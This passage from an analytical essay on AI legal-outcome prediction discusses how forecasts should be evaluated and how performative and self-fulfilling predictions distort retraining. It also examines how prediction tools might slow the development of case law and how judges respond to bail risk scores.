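The civil-litigation study by Lera and colleagues, which used only documents filed before each result, is probably the best evidence so far on ordinary cases. Its accuracy was 61%, against 45% for always guessing "settlement", which is good reason to think models can forecast ordinary cases to some extent. The study can't show whether they do it better than lawyers, because no lawyer forecast the same cases.

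A full test would therefore need lawyers to make forecasts on the same day as the model and from the same documents. It should also include forecasts from the lawyers handling each case, who know things that are not in the file. A model could be less accurate than those lawyers and still be useful if combining its forecasts with theirs was more accurate than using theirs alone.

The test should score probabilities as well as winners. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. A forecaster who gives a plaintiff an 80% chance scores 0.04 if she wins and 0.64 if she loses, and a lower average over many cases is better. Stiglitz's model scored 0.17 on the justices' votes. That is better than the score of about 0.23 that a program would have earned by giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal, the actual rate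 that term. Stiglitz compares the model with a program that gives every vote a 100% chance of reversal, which scored 0.35 and is easier to beat.

Beating the base rate is harder than it sounds. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested leading language models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than a program that answered every question with the 40% base rate. GPT-5.2, using very high reasoning effort, picked outcomes about as accurately as other models but had the worst calibration. These were general questions and the models are now a year old, but a legal tool could fail in the same way.

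The organisers would have to decide in advance how to count settlements. If they dropped every case that settled, the selection effect could make the results a poor guide for a client whose case has just begun. They should also use far more than 56 cases. With 1,000 cases, the confidence interval around 82% would be about five percentage points wide instead of 20. Busy lower courts decide enough cases to make this practical. A company such as Pre/Dicta could start by lodging its forecasts with a university, which would have to keep them sealed until the rulings came out. Otherwise, parties who saw a forecast might settle or drop the case, changing the result it was supposed to predict.

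## How a prediction can bring about the outcome it predicts

Lawyers, funders and insurers buy forecasts to act on them, and their actions can change the result. A prediction is self-fulfilling when people act on it in ways that make the predicted outcome more likely. Suppose a model gives Pattie a 30% chance of winning, so her lawyer does little work on the claim, and she loses. The forecast looks correct, even if she would have won with a well-prepared case.

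A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If the lawyer responds to the 30% forecast by finding another witness and Pattie wins, the forecast looks wrong even though it helped her. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call such predictions self-negating. In their example, a hospital predicts which patients will soon return and arranges extra care that keeps them at home.

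### How people act on a forecast

A claimant who sees a low forecast may make it come true by dropping her claim or settling for little. The Mexico City trial is direct evidence that litigants respond to predictions, though not always in ways that fulfil them. When Sadka and colleagues checked the court's records in 2020, cases in the group offered predictions were about seven percentage points more likely to have settled and about seven points less likely to have ended in defeat for the worker. The share of wins in court barely changed. It seems that some workers who would have lost took a modest settlement instead, so the warning helped prevent some of the losses it predicted.

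In the group offered predictions, 29% of settlements were within 25% of the model's figure, compared with 24% in the group without them, so the parties did not simply adopt the predicted amount. But the model was trained on the court's own records, so the trial can't show what happens when a forecast is much too low and workers who believe it give up good claims.

A lawyer or litigation funder can help a low forecast come true by responding to it with less investment in the claim. Without an expert report or a reply to a motion, the claim is more likely to fail. Its failure may also lower the forecasts for later claimants, because the strongest predictors in the model built by Lera and colleagues were the win rates in similar earlier cases. The argument that low forecasts can affect outcomes in this way is based on lawyers' incentives and on a comparison with medicine, where doctors also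 ration treatment partly by its expected result.

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect an extremely poor recovery and agree with his family to withdraw life support. He dies, so nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong. Similarly, if a lawyer turns away a client because of a low forecast, there may be no way to find out whether the forecast was wrong.

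Doctors disagree about how often a poor prognosis leads them to withdraw treatment from patients who would have recovered. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on a standard coma scale had a good outcome six months later. It also mentions patients who recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawing treatment to allow for organ donation. But *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* found no unexpected late recoveries among patients who stayed on treatment despite a poor prognosis. The doctors in that study combined several tests and usually waited at least a week. If law is similar, more mistakes will go unnoticed when a forecast is based only on a first phone call than when it is based on a full case file.

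A judge who defers to a prediction of a case's outcome helps make it come true, because her ruling is the outcome. The direct evidence that judges defer in this way comes from studies of risk scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, agreed with a risk score's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they could see the score. It is reasonable to infer from this result that judges would defer to outcome predictions too.

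A high risk score can prevent the outcome it predicts. If it leads a judge to detain a defendant, he can't miss a hearing or commit a crime in the community while he is in jail. But detention can damage his defence. He will find it harder to meet his lawyer and look for witnesses, and pleading guilty may be the quickest way home. The economists Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang found in 2018 that detention before trial made conviction more likely, mainly through guilty pleas, and reduced later employment in formal jobs. This is fairly strong evidence because they compared defendants who happened to get stricter bail judges with those who happened to get more lenient ones.

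A conviction can then raise the defendant's next score. The Public Safety Assessment, the score that the Dane County judges saw, uses age and eight facts about a person's criminal history. *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann, 2026) describes a wider loop in which a "risky" label limits someone's opportunities, and the resulting contact with institutions creates more records for the next assessment. This argument is conceptual. Dobbie and his co-authors found no net effect of detention on future crime, so the evidence that detention leads to convictions is stronger than the evidence that it leads to reoffending.

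Raw arrest figures can't show whether cash bail itself leads to more arrests. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) examined Utah defendants whom a risk assessment recommended for release, in cases where the judge did not see the assessment. Within two years, police had rearrested 9.8% of those released without cash bail and 14.0% of those whom the judge required to pay it. The judges may have recognised the riskier defendants, or cash bail may have made rearrest more likely by keeping some people in jail long enough to lose their jobs.

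Imai and colleagues use "backlash" for defendants who would not reoffend if released without cash bail but would reoffend if the judge imposed it. An ordinary risk score can't identify them, because it estimates only what happens without intervention. The researchers propose scores that also account for what would happen under cash bail.

### Models that change their own data

Machine learning usually assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the cases it will face. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when they do, and calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, the extra cost makes default more likely.

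The worry that a prediction can change the outcome is older than machine learning. A later article with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who believed that people's reactions to forecasts made economic forecasting futile. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani later argued that a forecaster could, in principle, find a prediction that would still be correct after people reacted to it.

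Perdomo and colleagues measure a model's error on the results that arise once people use it. They call this the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z for a case and its result, ℓ for the penalty for a wrong forecast, and E for the average. D(θ) is the mix of cases and results that arises when people use a model with those settings. Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both the forecasts and the results used to judge them.

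A model is stable if retraining it on the results it has influenced gives the same model again:

θ* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

### How retraining can correct an error

Suppose judges without a forecast would allow 50% of a certain type of claim, but a faulty model gives each claim a 30% chance of success. If the judges give the forecast 40% of the weight and their own view 60%, they will allow 42% of the claims (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42).

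A company that compares its 30% forecast with the 42% success rate will measure an error of 12 points, but the true error is 20 points because half the claims would have succeeded without the forecast. If the company retrains the model on each round of results, the forecast moves back towards 50%.

| Round | Forecast | Claims that succeed | Measured error (points) | True error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
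| 1 | 30% | 42% | 12 | 20 |
| 2 | 42% | 46.8% | 4.8 | 8 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 48.7% | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 48.7% | 49.5% | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The measured error is always 60% of the true error, because the judges' deference to the forecast hides the other 40%. Retraining the model still works here because the judges' own view keeps pulling the results towards 50%, but it only helps later claimants. In the first round, eight in every 100 claimants lose because of the forecast, and their cases are not reopened when the model improves the next year.

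*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the general condition under which repeated retraining is certain to reach a single stable point. The sensitivity of the results to changes in the model, ε, must be smaller than γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the penalty curves around its lowest point and β measures how quickly the slope of the penalty can change. In this example, with squared error as the penalty, the condition means that judges must give the forecast less than 100% of the weight.

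Heavy deference can still make the correction very slow. If judges gave the forecast 90% of the weight, they would allow 32% of the claims in the first round, and the company would measure an error of only two points. It would need to retrain the model 29 times to bring the true error below one point.

### When retraining fails

If a model predicts that 30% of claims will succeed and judges defer to it completely, they will allow 30% of the claims and the model's measured error will be zero. Retraining the model on those decisions will produce the same 30% forecast. A forecast of 10% or 80% would also have come true, so courts cannot learn anything about the claims from the model's perfect record.

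Retraining also fails if the forecasts permanently change judges' own views. Suppose after a year of low forecasts, judges come to think of 42% as the normal success rate. The retrained model also gives 42%, so 42% of claims succeed and the measured error is again zero. The law hasn't changed, but eight more claimants in every 100 now lose. Perdomo and colleagues' basic framework leaves out this possibility because it assumes the same model produces the same results no matter when people use it.

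A low forecast can also come true because it leads claimants to give up. Suppose 100 workers file claims, and half would win at a hearing. After seeing a forecast that gives them a 30% chance of winning, 40 withdraw. The other 60 go to a hearing, and 30 win. If the developer counts withdrawn claims as losses, as the UK Employment Tribunal study did, the recorded win rate will be 30%, matching the forecast. Excluding withdrawn claims would give the correct 50% here, but only because strong and weak claims were equally likely to be withdrawn.

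Claims that nobody files leave no record. If every lawyer turns away a certain type of client, the developer never gets a result that could correct the forecast.

Even when retraining reaches a stable point, that point may be unfair to claimants. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their formula also fits lawyers' effort. Suppose that, without forecasts, one type of claim wins 30% of the time and another 70%. Lawyers work harder on claims with forecasts above 50% and less hard on those below, which raises or lowers the win rate by a fifth of the gap between the forecast and 50%. A forecast of 30% therefore lowers the weaker claims' win rate by four points, to 26%. With retraining, the forecast and the win rate both settle at 25%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but five in every 100 claimants with the weaker type of claim lose because of its forecasts.

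The developer could get an even better score by exaggerating. A forecast of about 17% would push the weaker claims' win rate down to about 23%. Although this forecast is further from the actual win rate, its average squared error is lower, because the results have become more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can have far more performative risk than the best possible model, and they look for ways to minimise that risk directly. This example is a reason for courts not to make low performative risk their only goal.

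Accuracy after launch can also hide harm. Suppose a legal aid office prepares every case thoroughly and wins 70 of 100 strong claims and 50 of 100 weak ones. It then uses a predictor to identify the weak claims and gives those clients only brief advice, so it wins just 30 of their claims. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, counting ties as half. By this measure, the predictor's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, although 20 more clients have lost.

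van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved a general version of this result for medicine. In their simple model with two groups of patients, it happens whenever doctors used to treat everyone, the treatment helps both groups, and doctors now reserve it for the group with the better forecast. Conversely, a model that directs effective help to people with poor forecasts can become less accurate because the help works. A legal aid office should therefore not take rising accuracy as proof that a predictor is helping its clients, or falling accuracy as a reason to abandon it.

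van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in their model, a predictor that is well calibrated both before and after launch has not changed any outcomes, so they consider it useless for treatment decisions. A legal forecast could still be useful in that situation, for example by telling an insurer how much money to set aside.

### Withholding predictions at random

To find out how much a forecast changes outcomes, researchers need to know what would happen without it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that performative risk does not provide this comparison, because it measures only how models perform once they are in use.

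The simplest method is to withhold some predictions at random. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment in Dane County in which a court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge received the risk score. In Utah, Imai and colleagues randomised by defendant, so someone arrested twice stayed in the same group.

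In the retraining example, 50% of the claims without a forecast would succeed, compared with 42% of the claims with one. Comparing the two groups would show that the forecast lowered the success rate by eight points and that its true error was 20 points. Researchers would need about 600 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point difference.

The developer can also retrain the model using only cases in which no forecast was given, known as a holdout set. The next forecast would then be about 50%, even if judges defer completely to the forecasts they see. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) explains that the developer has to create this group deliberately. People who received a score but no intervention are not a substitute, and in law the same applies to claimants who saw a low forecast and sued anyway.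 Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total loss from using the method grows more slowly than the population, rising only about fourfold when the population grows eightfold.

A trial that withholds predictions case by case can understate their effect if judges apply what they learn from the forecasts to cases without one. Suppose judges allowed 50% of claims before they saw any forecasts, and low forecasts gradually reduce that to 45% for claims without a forecast and 39% for claims with one. The trial would show an effect of six points, although the success rate for claims with a forecast has fallen by 11 points.

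In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) warn that a judge who sees scores in only half her cases may ignore them to treat everyone consistently, so the trial would underestimate the scores' effect when used in every case. If judges stop responding after too many high-risk warnings, the trial would overestimate that effect. Raji and Liu suggest randomising by judge as well, so that some judges always see scores and others never do. In simulations based on the Dane County data, the choice of design changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and very little for white men. They had to assume how judges would react, so these figures show only that the design can matter a great deal. Randomising by judge also requires many judges, because the decisions of a few may differ for reasons unrelated to the scores.

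To detect claims that people never file, researchers have to start following people before they file. Sadka and colleagues did this in the third phase of the Mexican experiment, where the day a worker visited the court determined whether she received a prediction. They telephoned the workers two weeks and two months later, reached 89% at least once, and checked court records for lawsuits and settlements. This let them also follow workers who never sued.

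In one of the courtrooms, the researchers also gave some parties a leaflet about the court's conciliation service, with no prediction. The leaflet had no effect on settlement, which suggests that the predictions mattered and not just the researchers' attention. Such trials are harder to run now because people in the comparison group may get a forecast from a general language model.

Withholding a useful prediction can harm the people who go without it. A defendant might stay in jail because his case number meant that the judge never saw his low risk score, and a worker who isn't shown a prediction might spend years on a hopeless claim. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same problem for patients. Asking for volunteers to go without scores respects people's choices, but volunteers rarely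 represent everyone. Withholding scores from whole hospitals treats each hospital's patients alike but makes their care depend on where they live. Choosing individuals at random gives the best data, but usually without their consent.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that withholding some predictions is often more ethical than giving them to everyone, because otherwise everyone has to rely on a model with hidden errors. This argument is strongest when nobody knows whether the tool helps. In the retraining example, claimants who get no forecast win more often. The argument is weaker once a trial has shown that a score safely keeps people out of jail, because each person in the comparison group then risks being jailed so that the model can be improved for others.

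A court can introduce the tool in one courtroom after another, in random order, so that everyone eventually gets any benefit and the courtrooms still waiting serve as a comparison group. The court loses that group when the last courtroom starts using the tool, and new errors can then go unnoticed.

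## How prediction can slow the development of case law

An accurate forecast can help the person who receives it but harm others. When a claimant drops a weak claim or settles a doubtful one, the court loses a chance to decide a point of law. Pattie may be glad to settle, but the company's other drivers and the people they injure will still not know whether the law treats the drivers as employees.

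### How courts make law from disputes

Because common-law rulings bind later courts, each case can add detail to a rule. Suppose a court finds that Xavier, a driver, is an employee because the company sets his hours. The next driver chooses his own hours, but the company sets his prices, so a court has to decide whether the first ruling covers him too. After a few dozen such cases, the rule is far more detailed, although no court has overruled anything. Stiglitz thinks most legal change happens this way.

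Courts sometimes have to apply an old rule to a situation its drafters did not foresee. In *Elisa B. v. Superior Court* (2005), the California Supreme Court required a woman to support twins whom her partner conceived by artificial insemination while they were together. The statute used the terms "mother" and "father", and the court had no earlier case on the same facts. It reasoned from decisions about other unusual families, including one about a woman who had raised her half-brother as her son. A lawyer who looked only for wins in similar cases would have found little reason to take the claim.

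Scholars disagree about why case law tends to improve. Richard Posner argued that judges weigh costs and benefits. Paul Rubin argued in 1977 that bad rules cost one side more than they save the other, so they attract more lawsuits and give courts more chances to replace them. Stiglitz points out that every such theory requires a steady flow of cases.

### Which disputes reach judgment

In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein proposed that parties settle the cases that one side is clearly going to win, so the cases that courts decide tend to be close. Scholars call this the selection hypothesis.

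Suppose a court will hold a driver liable if he was going faster than 50 km/h, and each side can estimate his speed to within 5 km/h. If he was driving at 80, both sides know he will lose, so they settle. If he was driving at 51, the injured person may estimate 55 and the driver 47. Both then expect to win, so they go to trial. Trials therefore cluster around the 50 km/h line, and plaintiffs win about half of them. The one-half win rate depends on both sides having similar amounts at stake, because a party with more to lose will fight weaker cases.

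Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee reviewed four decades of work on the hypothesis in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025). They found strong support for the general idea that litigated disputes are not a random sample, but modest evidence for the prediction that plaintiffs will win about half of trials. Most other models of litigation do not support that prediction.

Stiglitz argues that the usual test, counting wins, is flawed because plaintiffs would also win half their trials if half the cases were certain wins and half were certain losses. He therefore looked at his model's probabilities of reversal for the Supreme Court's 2024 term. Most were somewhat above 50%, with an average of 65%, and very few cases looked like certain losses for either side. He attributes the tilt towards reversal to the justices, who choose their cases and tend to pick rulings they want to overturn.

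This fits the hypothesis, but a model also gives middling probabilities when it has too little information to separate strong cases from weak ones. Every prediction that Stiglitz's model made with at least 75% confidence was correct, so some of those cases may have been more certain than its probabilities implied. Its accuracy also fell from 82% to 71% without the transcripts of oral argument, which parties don't have when deciding whether to settle before the argument.

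Better prediction would make the selection stricter. If software let both sides estimate the driver's speed to within 1 km/h, only cases between 49 and 51 would go to trial. The court would hear fewer cases, and all of them would be close under the existing rule. Someone hit at 40 km/h might want to argue that 50 is too fast near a school. Her case could change the rule, but the software would forecast a very low chance of winning.

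### Fewer chances to revise old rules

Stiglitz's first concern is that litigants will adapt to the law as it was. Models learn from past decisions, so they may predict that a claim will fail even though courts have recently become willing to accept it. If lawyers rely on those forecasts, judges will have fewer opportunities to reconsider old rules.

Stiglitz's main example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Court had allowed segregation on the theory that separate facilities could be equal. In the years before *Brown*, it had begun to insist on real equality between separate facilities but had refused to reconsider the theory. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case against segregation, doubted that a majority of the justices would overrule *Plessy*. Stiglitz thinks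 a predictive model would probably have forecast a loss too.

Marshall went ahead anyway, and Stiglitz accepts that other determined litigants would do the same, so he expects prediction to slow legal change rather than halt it. *Brown* is also unusual because a national civil rights organisation supported it as part of a long campaign. The concern is more convincing for a driver who has a new argument about his contract, no organisation behind him and a lawyer who needs to earn a fee.

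Stiglitz also worries that courts will publish fewer reasons. Lower courts and the public learn from judgments how a rule applies and why, but they can't learn this from settlements, which are often confidential. The legal scholar Owen Fiss made this objection to settlement in the 1980s. It applies even to cases that would not have changed the law, because people learn a rule's limits from ordinary decisions on either side of them.

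Fewer judgments would also leave developers with fewer results, and less of the reasoning behind them, for retraining their models. This problem is separate from the distorted results described in the previous section. Stiglitz suggests that the process might partly correct itself. As the models got worse, parties would misjudge their chances more often and take more disputes to court, which would produce new judgments. He sees no guarantee that the resulting balance would be healthy.

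### What the public loses when a claimant stays home

Suppose a claimant has a novel claim worth 100, and bringing it would cost her 20. If she believes she has a 30% chance of winning, she expects to come out 10 ahead, so she sues. If she learns from an accurate model that the true chance is 10%, she expects to lose 10, so she doesn't sue.

The model has given her good advice. But a win would have set the rule for a thousand later disputes. Suppose the new rule would be better than the old one by 1 in each of them, perhaps because companies would take more care. The win would then be worth 1,000 to other people, and a 10% chance of it would be worth 100. The lawsuit would cost 40 if the defendant also spent 20, so the public would gain 60 on average from a lawsuit that she was right to avoid. (The award itself doesn't count, because her gain is the defendant's loss.)

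A litigant who overestimates her chances may pursue a case she would otherwise settle, and the court's decision can clarify the law for others. An accurate forecast corrects her overconfidence, making her more likely to settle and leave the legal question undecided. More accurate models therefore make this problem worse.

The example assumes that the new rule would improve the law. Many novel claims rightly fail, and if this one would make each later dispute worse by 1, her decision not to bring it would spare the public an expected loss of 100. The example also assumes that a defeat would leave the law unchanged, but a defeat might strengthen the old rule and discourage a better-prepared claimant. The harm from accurate forecasts therefore depends on how many of the claims they discourage would have improved the law, which is hard to estimate because claims that were never brought are hard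 to count.

### Evidence from consumer contracts and arbitration

The best evidence on what happens when courts decide fewer cases comes from areas of law where this has happened for reasons other than prediction. Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler (2020), in *The Hollowed Out Common Law*, studied disputes over electronic consumer contracts, such as the terms that people accept with a click. They found that the law settled on one or a few influential decisions, usually from a federal appeals court, which later courts, even state high courts, followed whichever state's law applied. Contract law in the United States belongs mainly to the states, so one would expect each state's highest court to settle its own rules. Stiglitz cites the study as evidence that state courts were deciding fewer of these disputes and so doing less to develop the law.

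They call this a "tournament effect". An area of law can become settled with few cases, which may somewhat reassure people who want predictable rules. But a mistake in the winning decision could spread across the country, with few later cases to expose it.

Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler conjecture that arbitration clauses and bans on joining claims together may have reduced the number of court cases. Myriam Gilles went further in 2016 and predicted that arbitration would end the development of common law for entire categories of cases.

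Arbitration, like settlement, usually leaves no public precedent. But a mandatory arbitration clause keeps both strong and weak claims out of court, while a forecast mainly discourages people from bringing claims that look weak. Prediction should therefore keep fewer cases out of court than such a clause does, but those cases are more likely to challenge existing law.

Lawyers can also turn away difficult claims without software. In 2014 and 2015, before prediction tools were widely available, many American employment lawyers who represented workers thought poorly of discrimination claims and were moving to wage and hour disputes, which are easier to prove. Some people with good discrimination claims could not find a lawyer. Software trained on the resulting cases could reinforce this pattern.

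A fall in the number of cases does not by itself prove that the law is working badly. Abramowicz (2026), in *Law's Cost Disease*, points out that contract lawsuits may be rare because contracts are so clear that few people break them, or because suing is so expensive that people break them freely. He also argues that rising legal costs may help explain the long decline in American trials, though he accepts that he can't establish the cause. Researchers measuring the effect of prediction will have to separate it from that older trend.

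### Cheaper lawsuits could have the opposite effect

The technology that discourages some claims also makes all claims cheaper to bring. *Hyperlaw* (Thompson, 2026) cites research in which AI raised law students' productivity on legal tasks by up to 130%. If legal costs fell in proportion, the novel claim would cost just under 9 to bring instead of 20, and the claimant would sue even if she knew her chance of winning was only 10%. This assumption is generous because 130% is the top of the range, lawyers may keep some of the savings, and AI does not reduce court fees.

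Thompson expects cheaper litigation to speed up legal change most in tort law, for the reasons given earlier. He thinks tort rules might adjust to driverless cars in a decade or less, whereas the common law took decades to adjust to railways. In contract law, change could speed up or slow down. AI also helps lawyers write more complete contracts, which leave less to argue about, but people have less reason to pay for a thorough contract if a lawsuit is cheap. He adds that if the law changed very fast, investors might hold back because they could not tell which rules would apply to them.

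American federal courts are already getting more cases from people without lawyers. *The New Pro Se* (2026), an analysis of about 2.8 million civil filings, found that the share of plaintiffs who represented themselves rose from 11.3% before generative AI became widely available to 16.9% afterwards. The increase remained after adjustment for the existing trend. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, citing a similar study by Shah and Levy, reports 41,490 such filings in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly double the earlier average.

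Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy can't prove that AI caused the increase. That is fair, since the timing fits but other things changed in the same years. Even if AI is the cause, more filings may not produce more new law. According to The Decoder, the growth is concentrated in civil rights complaints, consumer credit disputes and foreclosures, which rely mostly on standard documents. A plaintiff who files a standard complaint is unlikely to ask the court to change a rule. The figures also cover only federal courts, while more than 90% of American civil cases go to state and local courts, which develop most tort and contract law.

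Courts will influence the result too. Thompson warns that overloaded courts may raise filing fees or tighten the rules on who can sue, which would screen out some of the claims that could have changed the law. Abramowicz suggests that if trials become cheaper, judges could instead let more cases continue to a verdict. Judges already consider the cost of a trial, often without saying so, when they decide whether to end a case early.

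### Who could keep novel claims coming

Supporters of prediction can reply that organisations will pay for the claims that individuals drop. In the example, ten different novel claims, each with a 10% chance, would cost 200 to bring and produce one win of 100 on average. A commercial litigation funder would refuse, because it would lose 100. A civil rights group or a public agency might accept that loss to establish a rule worth 1,000 to other people. Accurate forecasts would also help it plan, by showing how many claims it would probably have to fund.

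This works best for causes that already have organisations behind them. Few donors will pay to clarify a clause in a delivery contract. Defendants can also avoid a precedent by settling. If losing would cost a company 100 in the current case and the new rule would cost it 1 in each of the thousand later disputes, its total loss would be 1,100. It would therefore pay up to 110 to remove a 10% risk of losing, which is more than the claimant could win in court. American lawyers have to follow their clients' decisions about settlement, so an organisation that wanted a precedent could spend years on a case and not get one because the client settled.

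Prediction is less likely to slow the development of criminal law. Stiglitz notes that defendants facing prison will pursue arguments with little chance of success because they have so much to lose. A forecast of poor odds is less likely to stop them, so criminal courts will probably keep hearing new arguments.

Another reply is that settling easy cases frees judges to spend more time on hard ones. Stiglitz counts this among the benefits of prediction, and it follows from the selection hypothesis. The extra time could improve the reasoning in the cases that remain. But a challenge to a settled rule looks like an easy case until one succeeds, and extra time doesn't help a court reconsider a rule that nobody challenges.

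Legislatures can also change old rules without waiting for a lawsuit. Unlike courts, they can consult widely and rewrite a whole area of law at once. But they are slow to take up small problems, and they often learn about defects in the law from reported cases. Legislation can also be the problem. The families in *Brown* were challenging segregation that state laws required or allowed, so waiting for legislation would have done little to help them.

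Prediction software might also help to identify areas of law that need attention. Stiglitz suggests that legislators or judges could clarify areas where his model predicts poorly, such as criminal procedure. He acknowledges that poor results may instead reflect a weakness in the model or the long-shot arguments that defendants bring. For individual claims, a useful tool would distinguish a 10% forecast based on fifty defeats from one based on only two old decisions. A claimant with the second kind of forecast would still expect to lose 10, but the distinction would help a test-case funder to find her.

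Training the model more heavily on novel claims that succeeded, so that it gives such claims higher forecasts, would be a bad solution. A claimant's own adviser would mislead her about her chances, and she would then pay for a case because the public benefits from the development of the law.

### Making courts harder to predict

Stiglitz thinks the best amount of predictability lies between none and total, and that courts can adjust it because they control much of the data. He discusses when to name the judges who will hear a case, whether to sign opinions and whether to publish dissents.

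Each of these controls would work by making forecasts less accurate, which is a crude way to encourage novel claims. Less accurate forecasts would lead some claimants to overestimate their chances and sue, but others would underestimate theirs and give up good claims. Large firms would also keep what they have learned about judges from experience.

When a court discloses which judges will hear a case is the easiest thing to change, because court staff can do it without asking judges to work differently. Some federal appeals courts name the judges about two months before argument, while others wait until that morning. Late disclosure would make it harder for parties to settle to avoid particular judges, but courts would have more cases to hear and lawyers would have less time to prepare for their judges. It would also do little for the claimant in the example, who gives up before she files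 anything, and nothing at the Supreme Court, where all nine justices normally sit.

Unsigned opinions would make it harder for a model to learn how each judge thinks. A model can learn the most when each judge writes a separate opinion, as the early US Supreme Court's judges did. Stiglitz stresses that an unsigned opinion can still be fully reasoned, although many of the Supreme Court's unsigned emergency rulings are not. Unsigned opinions would also make it harder for the public to hold individual judges responsible for their reasoning, and judges might decide differently if nobody knew who had written each opinion. To hide authorship, a court would have to leave most of its opinions unsigned, because researchers have used AI to identify the likely authors of unsigned opinions by comparing them with signed work.

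A ban on publishing dissents would remove more information, because a model could no longer learn from individual votes. The Court of Justice of the European Union and France's highest administrative court publish no dissents, and Germany's Constitutional Court published none until 1971. Stiglitz acknowledges that a ban would be a dramatic step for the United States. It could also defeat its own purpose, since a dissent preserves an argument that a later court may adopt. Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only dissenter in *Plessy*, and his published opinion gave later opponents of segregation an argument from within the Court.

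## What judges do when they are shown a prediction

Opponents of showing judges predictions assume that judges would find them hard to ignore, while supporters assume that judges would use them well. American courts have given judges risk scores at bail and sentencing hearings for years, so researchers can test both assumptions, at least for this kind of prediction.

A judge who agrees with a score has not necessarily deferred to it. Suppose judges would release 85 of 100 low-risk defendants without a score and 88 with one. They agree with the score in 88% of these cases, but it changes only three decisions. To measure deference, researchers need to find out what judges would have decided without the score. To know whether deferring helped, they also need to find out whether the judge's original decision or the score was right.

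### What a score could achieve in theory

Much of the hope for risk scores comes from a study of bail in New York. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. It could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing a court date, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), but violent crime also fell in the simulations.

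To estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the court having assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The two judges see similar people, so researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose later conduct they know, and let the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest to jail. That leaves 80 free, the same number as under the strict judge. If 10 of the strict judge's 80 miss court and only 7 of the algorithm's 80 do, the algorithm has chosen better.

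This comparison can't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For them, the researchers had to try different assumptions about how they would have behaved if released.

The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and to treat low-risk people accused of serious crimes as dangerous.

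A model trained to predict the judges' own decisions, as outcome prediction tools are, did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves, probably because it leaves out their inconsistency from one case to the next. This supports Kahneman and his co-authors' argument about noise. But the law required these judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee or be arrested again, and few other judicial decisions have a single, measurable aim.

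Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his estimate that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm decide the cases those judges got wrong would have improved the results. Whether it should have decided every case depends on how one weighs jailing people against letting some of them miss court.

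In all these simulations the algorithm makes the decision. In a real court the judge makes it, and she may ignore the score.

### Kentucky's recommendation to release

Since 1976, Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. In June 2011, the state required judges to consider the results and began recommending that they not demand money bail from anyone with a low or moderate score.

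Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, The Intercept (2020) reports, and Stevenson told the reporter that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

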